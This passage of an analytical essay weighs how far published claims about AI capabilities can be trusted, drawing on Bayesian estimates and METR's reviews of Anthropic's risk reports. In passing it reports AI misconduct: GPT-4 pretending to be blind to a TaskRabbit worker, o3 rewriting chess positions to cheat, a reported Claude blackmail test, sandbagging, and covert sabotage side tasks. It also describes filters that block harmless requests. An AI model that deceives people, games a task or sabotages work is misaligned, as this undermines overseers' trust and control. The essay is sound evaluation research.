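Retelling makes the problem worse when it drops details. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs, and pretended to be blind. The story reached the *New York Times*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that later accounts often omit the role of a researcher, who had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model because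 it could not do so itself.

On the other hand, the record may leave out dangerous abilities, because testers may not have looked for them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the independent evaluation group METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test its capabilities and used five tasks, chosen mainly to show how the model might speed up AI research. Somebody who gets a model to help with a crime also has no reason to publish the method.

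Developers also have reasons to withhold what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. The redactions concerned the pace of research, not overlooked abilities in particular, but the same motives would apply to any ability that a competitor or an attacker could copy.

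The published record therefore probably contains too many striking abilities and too few dangerous ones. Cutting the estimated miss rate by the same fraction for every kind of ability would correct the overestimate for striking abilities but worsen the underestimate for dangerous ones.

### What one new report is worth

A reader who comes across a new claim doesn't need the overall miss rate so much as a way to judge that claim. Bayes' rule provides one:

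odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing such a report if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model does not.

Suppose a reader gives a model a 10% chance of having some ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. A researcher would report finding the ability 60% of the time if it were real and 20% if it were not, so a report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. An independent team then repeats the test on new questions. The repeat test would succeed 80% of the time if the ability were real and 8% if it were not, so a success multiplies the odds by 10, to 30 to 9, or 77%.

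The failed claims help to estimate the 20% chance of a false report. That chance is much higher if the researcher let a language model mark the answers and allowed many attempts, as in the MIT case. If it is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the reader's estimate should rise only from 10% to about 12%. Replications that reuse the same leaked questions would also add almost no evidence, however many teams ran them.

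By the same figures, a failed replication proves little. If the independent team finds nothing, the probability drops from 25% to about 7%, only slightly below the 10% the reader started with.

### When the discount changes a decision

Whether 7% is low enough to ignore depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and suppose that missing it costs k times as much as taking a precaution that proves needless. The expected cost of doing nothing is then p × k, and the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Acting is cheaper if

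p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless precaution, the precaution is justified when the estimated miss rate is above about 2%. A fall in the estimate from 25% to 15% would not change the decision, nor would a failed replication that left it at 7%. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and the four refuted reports in the invented example would reverse the decision.

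The value of k must be an average, because most overlooked abilities do no harm. If only one miss in ten leads to harm, that harm must be 500 times as bad as a needless precaution for k to be 50. The value also depends on the precaution. One that is ten times as burdensome lowers k from 50 to 5 and raises the threshold to about 17%. The same doubt can therefore justify filtering a model's answers but not delaying its release.

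Anthropic has made this trade explicitly in biology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company wants to miss almost no attempts to misuse its models for weapons, and accepts that its filters will therefore block many harmless requests. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their more permissive models.

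Anthropic had acted without proof of danger before, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model made participants in a test of bioweapons-related planning 2.5 times as successful, just below the level set for those safeguards.

### Clean tests as lower bounds

Some researchers would say the miss rate hardly matters, because a test can never show where a model's abilities end. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a successful attempt conclusively establishes an ability, so developers must at least guard against the abilities they have seen. Developers cannot learn from the test how much further they should go. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it might do considerably better at real tasks.

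This argument doesn't depend on past discoveries, so the failed claims can't refute it. Other researchers also doubt what a failed search can show. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) asks what anyone learns when a red team, a group of people trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, finds nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

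The weak point is the word "conclusively". GPT-4's 100% on the MIT questions was not a lower bound on anything, because it was wrong.

In practice, people also don't treat all clean tests as worthless. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It still calls for a large margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, because somebody may later connect the model to better tools. If the margin is wide enough, a tester can miss a good deal and still be right about the danger. The margin can therefore largely substitute for a true upper bound on the model's abilities, though it shrinks as models improve.

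### Reading too much into AI behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute make the best case for distrusting the discoveries. They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who lived with the animals wrote down the most impressive combinations without asking how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace of Columbia University, who had hoped to use his chimpanzee Nim as an interpreter in the jungle, recorded every session instead. The videos showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's best-known "sentences" was 16 signs long and only asked repeatedly for an orange.

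Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on AI. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer questions about hazardous subjects incorrectly, and it did. One would expect the same from a model that was just following instructions. In another study, researchers had models play chess against a much stronger program and counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although they may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, that it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

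They also suspect that frightening stories distort how people interpret the results. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. Nobody would cite the same wavering as evidence of a threat to humanity if the model were choosing which of two desserts to recommend.

Their criticism is strongest against claims about how often models do something, especially claims about propensity, which is what a model tends to do without instructions. It is weaker against claims that a model *can* do something. The sandbagging study shows that a model can hide what it knows from a tester, even if it shows nothing about whether models do so unprompted. An anecdote can also be a good start for a claim about ability. A Twitter user first reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess, and later games confirmed it, but Washoe's "water bird"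 was never confirmed in a similar way.

Summerfield and colleagues do not want to dismiss the danger. They ask for control conditions, counts and clearer theories because they take it seriously.

### Errors in both directions

The lower-bound argument is mainly about abilities that testers miss, and the comparison with apes is mainly about abilities that researchers imagine. Both mistakes can come from the same poor measurements. For example, a lenient grader can count failures as successes, while a test with too few questions can give a score of zero for a weak but real ability.

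Anthropic has come close to this view. In a November 2026 research post, quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, or how the answer options are arranged. Anthropic recommends checking model graders against human experts, and measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

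In an episode from early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work when told to do so. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says this disclosure made the reviewers slightly less worried about the ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

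A discredited discovery can justify more caution overall if it reduces confidence in tests that found no dangerous ability. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a hidden dangerous ability at 1% if those tests are sound and 10% if they are faulty. If the evaluator is 95% sure the tests are sound, the overall chance is about 1.5%. If the discredited discovery lowers that confidence to 80%, the chance rises to 2.8%, which would cross a 2% threshold for added precautions.

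A failed discovery is a reason to doubt the clean tests only if they share a fault. A prompt that leaked solutions to GPT-4 in 2023 is no reason to doubt a laboratory's hacking test in 2026, but a model grader that accepts wrong answers does cast doubt on other results from the same grader, whether positive or negative. Of the three views, the one that blames measurement fits the failed cases best, but it is the least convenient because it requires checking each test for faults.

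### What METR relied on

Several of METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments rely on the limits of what models can do. Reviewing a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose. But it considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's "limited capabilities".

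In its review of the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it objected that Anthropic had provided very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

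METR used the record of discoveries after release to fill part of this gap. The group wrote in its summary of the review (METR, 2026) that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

Such silence is stronger evidence against a hidden ability when people who found one would be likely to publicise it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden ability, a 60% chance that users would demonstrate it within a few weeks if it were real, and a 10% chance that a false claim would appear if it were not. A few weeks without any claims then lower the 10% chance that the ability exists to about 5%. If the chance of a false claim were 30%, the result would be only slightly different, at 6%. But if the ability is dangerous and the people who find it would publicise it only 20% of the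 time, silence lowers the 10% only to 9%, with the chance of a false claim still at 10%. Silence from users is no evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

By August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and could change suddenly with scale.

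METR responded to that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

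The October conclusion therefore rests largely on inferring what a model can do from what testers have seen it do, and post-release discoveries call that inference into question. The inference is defensible while the margin is wide, but there are signs that the margin is narrowing, at least for the automation of AI research. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top to be distinguished. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

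Refuted claims about GPT-4 or Qwen do not widen that margin. They would matter more if Anthropic or METR had inferred the danger from similar exam scores, but here the reassurance comes from the models' limits.

### Exams, psychology tests and dangerous abilities

Most of the failed claims concerned mathematics, forecasting or stories about mistaken beliefs. Whether they are relevant to hacking or weapons abilities depends on how testers measure those abilities.

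Hacking ability is often easy to check, because an attack on a test system either works or does not. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, and initially gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair the flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi was willing to take the company's word because it had identified numerous bugs and large technology firms were cooperating. A false claim would quickly have backfired. If a working attack is 100 times as likely when the ability is real, one verified example raises a 10% probability to 92%. The MIT students' criticisms have little bearing on such a result, although testers still have to check that the model used the intended flaw.

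A chatbot's ability to help with biological weapons is much harder to test, because nobody can let an amateur build one to see whether the help works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen as an example of an alternative. Such a test can fail in the same ways as the MIT exam. The questions may have leaked into the training data, guessing may earn points, and a high score may not mean that the model could help anyone in a laboratory.

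*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by Righetti that is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's position, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two concern different kinds of tests. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This applies to tests that are easier than the dangerous task, since completing the task itself proves the ability. For example, answering questions about biology is usually easier than helping a beginner make a weapon, so failing the questions suggests that the model can't do the harder task, as long as the testers made a serious effort to get the answers out of it.

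Memorised knowledge counts here, unlike in a test of reasoning, because an attacker can use it just as well. Trials that compare people with and without a model's help, like the one that produced the figure of 2.5 for Opus 4, avoid some of the problems of an exam because they measure the effect of that help. They still need a fair comparison group and a task that resembles the real one.

Psychology tests are more relevant to manipulation, but a score on false-belief stories does not measure whether the model can deceive anyone in a long conversation. o3-mini scored nearly perfectly on such stories but also strongly tended to treat well-informed people as mistaken, which would handicap a manipulator.
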